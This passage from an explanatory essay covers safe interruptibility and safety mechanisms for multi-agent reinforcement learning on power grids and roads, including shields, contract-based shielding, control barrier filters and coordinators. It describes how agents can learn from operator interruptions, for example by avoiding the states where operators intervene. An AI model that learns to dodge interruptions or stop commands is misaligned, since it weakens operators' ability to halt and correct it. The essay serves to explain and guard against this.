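- Exploration: even as $\theta_t$ rises towards 1, the agents try every action in every state infinitely often.
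- Independence: given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, the probability of any particular update does not depend on $\theta$.

$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}\mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t,\theta_t\bigr)=\mathbb{P}\bigl(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}\mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t\bigr)$$

One schedule that satisfies the exploration condition is $\theta_t=1-c'/\ln t$, with $c'$ no greater than 1. If $c'$ is 1, an agent still ignores about 7% of stop commands after a million steps, or nine and a half years at five minutes per step. No company should accept a stop button this unreliable on a live grid. But the schedule allows for an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step. If operators intervene rarely, the agents should get enough ordinary experience even if they always obey.

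### What an agent has to observe

The independence condition depends on what $a_t$ includes. Suppose A and the old B clear overloads on a line by rerouting, C holds back, and a controller is penalized 2 each time its switches are used. During repairs near B's substation, operators make B hold back in 99% of overloads.

If A observes the joint action, it learns that rerouting fails when B holds back. Its estimate for A and B rerouting together doesn't change, because that combination still works whenever it occurs. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners, which keep a separate estimate for every joint action, satisfy the definition if they explore enough and use an update rule that doesn't depend on $\theta$, such as Q-learning's. A method that observes joint actions but compresses them could still go wrong. VDN, for example, gives A a single value for rerouting, which depends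 on how often B reroutes.

An independent learner records only its own actions. If A learns this way, its records show that rerouting fails 99% of the time and carries an average penalty of 101 (99 for lost power and 2 for switching). The penalty for not rerouting is 100, so A learns not to reroute. When the repairs end, B reroutes alone and the overload remains.

El Mhamdi and colleagues' proof uses a simpler game, in which two agents earn 1 if they make the same choice. Suppose one agent tries the option its partner currently avoids. If the partner explores 10% of the time by picking at random between the two options, they match in 5% of attempts. If interruptions also force the partner to make its usual choice 80% of the time, they match in only 1%. The first agent's estimate of the avoided option's value therefore depends on interruptions it can't observe.

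The fix is to tell every agent when an interruption has affected any of them, and to discard those steps before the agents learn from them. With this change, independent learners also satisfy the definition, but they have less data to learn from. If operators interrupt each of eleven agents in a random 5% of steps, the group has to discard 43% of its data. Every supplier's controllers also have to receive the signal, and on a road, a car may have no way to detect that the driver of the car ahead has taken control.

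Orseau and Armstrong warned that deleting experience can mislead an agent. El Mhamdi and colleagues show that it doesn't in their model, where the decision to interrupt comes before the result of the step. A company could easily violate that condition. Suppose a switching action causes an overload in 10 of 100 uses, and operators step in after eight of the overloads. If engineers also delete the step that led to each intervention, the agent sees two overloads in 92 uses and learns that the action is nearly five times safer than it is.

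The proofs cover agents that observe the full state and keep their estimates in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network may fit too closely to the states that interruptions push the agents into. Even with tables, interruptions can make the agents settle on one convention instead of another.

Operators are responsible for their decision to interrupt, but the people who chose the learning method and the interruption signal are responsible for what the agents learn from it. Those people can check for problems by training one copy of the group with simulated interruptions and another without. If agents in the first copy spend less time in the states where operators intervene, or crowd their partners as Bob's car does, they are learning from the interruptions.

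### Shields

Operators can interrupt agents only if they notice the danger in time. A shield is a program that checks actions against a written safety rule and a model of the environment before agents carry them out. It can remove unsafe actions from an agent's options or replace them after the agent chooses them.

A central shield checks the whole joint action, but the computation needed to build one grows exponentially with the number of agents, according to *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021). The paper therefore uses several smaller shields, each of which covers part of the environment and replaces an unsafe action with a default such as staying still. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) describes a variant in which agents' shields merge when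 the agents come close to each other. Staying still is a poor default for a grid, since both incidents happened because controllers held back.

Giving each agent its own shield is cheaper but can block good actions. Suppose A and B can each open a switch to relieve a line, but opening both overloads another line:

| | B leaves its switch closed | B opens its switch |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves its switch closed | Safe | Safe |
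| A opens its switch | Safe, and best for the team | Unsafe |

A central shield blocks only the unsafe combination, in which both switches are open. If each agent instead has its own shield, which permits only actions that are safe whatever the partner does, neither agent can ever open its switch. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) solves an example with this structure by using a contract that gives each agent a duty. If B's duty is to leave its switch closed and B's shield enforces this, A can safely open its own. A program checks all the duties together before training, so each agent can rely on the others' duties without communicating with them.

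A contract could also have prevented both incidents. The safety rule would require at least two controllers to reroute during an overload. No single controller can guarantee this, so shields that allow for anything the partners might do would leave each controller with no permitted action. But if the contract requires A and B to reroute, C can take any action. Retraining B would then have done no harm, provided the company left B's shield in place, because the shield would have permitted B only to reroute.

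In three of Adalat and colleagues' six simulated tasks, the safety rule made ordinary per-agent shields impossible. One of these tasks was set in a warehouse, where an unloaded robot must not block another that is carrying a requested shelf. Whether a move is safe depends on what the carrier does at the same moment. In tasks where ordinary per-agent shields were possible, agents earned more reward with contracts than with those shields, and approached the results of a centrally controlled, shielded team. In the largest environments, the program considered up to 12,001 contracts and certified up to 390. During training, another program tried the certified contracts and favoured those that led to the most reward.

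That selection also determines which agents carry the duties, so a person should approve the contract before anyone uses it on a real system. Whoever writes the safety rule and the model is responsible for the actions the shield permits. If a loss occurs although every action was permitted, the rule, the model or an agent's observations must be wrong. If the log contains a forbidden action, the shield wasn't working. Harm from a wrongly blocked action is harder to see, so the log should include every blocked action for investigators to replay.

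### Splitting the duty to avoid a collision

A shield either permits an action or blocks it, but a car can brake a little or a lot. A control barrier filter changes the agents' intended controls as little as possible while keeping them safe. Let $b(x)$ be a safety margin that is positive when two cars are far enough apart and 0 at the limit. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, write the filter for two agents as

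$$\min_{u_1,u_2,\epsilon}\ \gamma_1\lVert u_1-u_1^{\text{des}}\rVert^2+\gamma_2\lVert u_2-u_2^{\text{des}}\rVert^2+\beta_1\lVert u\rVert^2+\beta_2\epsilon^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b(x)^{\top}\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr)+\alpha(b(x))\ \ge\ -\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\ge 0$$

Each $u_i$ is an agent's actual control, such as its acceleration, and $u_i^{\text{des}}$ is the control it would choose if it were alone. The functions $f$ and $g$ describe how the cars move. The first part of the constraint is the rate at which the margin changes, and $\alpha$ limits how fast it may shrink as the cars get closer. Both agents share this constraint, and the weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ divide the responsibility for satisfying it. A *larger* weight means *less* responsibility, because it increases the penalty for changing that agent's control.

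If the two cars must brake by 5 units in total, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, then car 1 brakes by 1 and car 2 by 4, ignoring the small $\beta_1$ term. The weights assign responsibility in advance, whereas a Shapley share divides a loss that has already happened.

The split works only if both cars use the same weights. If an update to car 2 reverses them, each car calculates the smaller share of the braking for itself. Both brake by 1, and the total is 2 instead of 5. Each car's own log would show that it had braked by its assigned share, so an investigator would have to compare the two logs. Whoever changed the weights in only one car would be at fault. The filter can also fail in a way that is visible in the log. The slack $\epsilon$ lets it return an answer when it can't fully meet the constraint, so a positive logged value means safety was not guaranteed at that moment.

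Remy and colleagues learn the weights from human drivers. Nobody can observe a driver's weights, so a neural network estimates them and the filter turns the estimates into accelerations. Training adjusts the network until these accelerations match what the drivers did. Because drivers vary, the network produces a range of possible splits for each scene. It handles up to six cars, which form 15 pairs with one constraint each.

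The data came from five minutes of traffic at one junction. Over one second, five versions of the model predicted the cars' positions with average errors of 0.18 to 0.22 metres. Assuming that every car headed for its top speed gave an error of 0.41 metres, and a network that predicted accelerations directly, without any split, gave 0.14. In one scene, the car that reached the junction first had little responsibility throughout, while a later car's responsibility grew as it approached.

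This evidence for the splits is weak. The two versions with the smallest average errors among the five had learned to give every car the same weight in every scene, so accurate predictions don't show that a split is right. Most cars were also driving at a steady speed, which gives little evidence about who gives way. Even a model that perfectly described how people drive wouldn't show how they ought to drive. If careful drivers usually yield to aggressive ones, the model will give the careful ones more of the duty, and a company that copies those weights is choosing to do the same.

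### Coordinators that choose among proposals

A central coordinator offers another point of control because it receives every proposed action before any is carried out. In de Mol and colleagues' grid design, tested in 28-day scenarios on a 14-substation grid, the choice of coordinator greatly affected how long the grid kept running. Without simulated line failures, a learned coordinator with rule-following regional agents kept it running for an average of 27.3 days. Trained regional agents under a coordinator that followed a fixed rule, choosing the substation most at risk, lasted 5.3 days, the same as doing nothing. With line failures, even the best design averaged only 3.9 days.

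These figures measure how well the coordinator runs the grid, not how well it catches dangerous proposals. The coordinator learns from the same kind of reward as the regional agents, so it may miss the same dangers they do. It also carries out only one region's proposal at a time. This prevents clashes between regions, but neither incident in the example would be avoidable, because clearing the overload requires two controllers to reroute at once.

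The people who approve the coordinator are responsible for the proposals it rejects as well as those it carries out. If the coordinator kept rejecting the right remedy, a log of executed actions would not show it, so the company should store all proposals and replay some of the rejected ones.

### Corrections that are meant to teach

Sometimes an operator wants the agent to learn from an override. Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, using five simulated drones that defend an airport against an intruder. People watched trained drones and corrected them by setting points for them to fly to. The team then trained new drones on 500 recorded successful episodes with corrections, penalizing the network whenever it did not rate the recorded action clearly above the others.

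In the harder of two scenarios, the new drones succeeded more than 80% of the time after 1,000 training episodes, while drones without this help needed at least 3,500. Corrections also worked better than 500 episodes in which people controlled all the drones, perhaps because the corrected flights covered more of the airspace. The 1,000 episodes don't include the training of the drones that people corrected, so the total saving is smaller than it looks.

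The 11 participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration when correcting drones than when controlling them all. Everyone did the full-control task first, though, so practice may explain part of the difference.

Training on corrections is the opposite of safe interruptibility, so the company has to decide which overrides the agents should learn from. They should not learn from an operator making B hold back because a repair crew is working nearby, but C should learn from an operator making it reroute because it has never learned to help. The operator knows the reason for the override and should record it at the time. The engineer who adds the correction to the training data is responsible for the lasting change, and should keep a copy of the old weights in case C starts rerouting where it shouldn't.

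A successful correction to one agent can also hide a fault in another. Once C reroutes on the line from incident 2, A and C clear the overload together, and nobody notices that the new B still holds back. People would discover the fault only when A or C failed, or when someone updated one of them.
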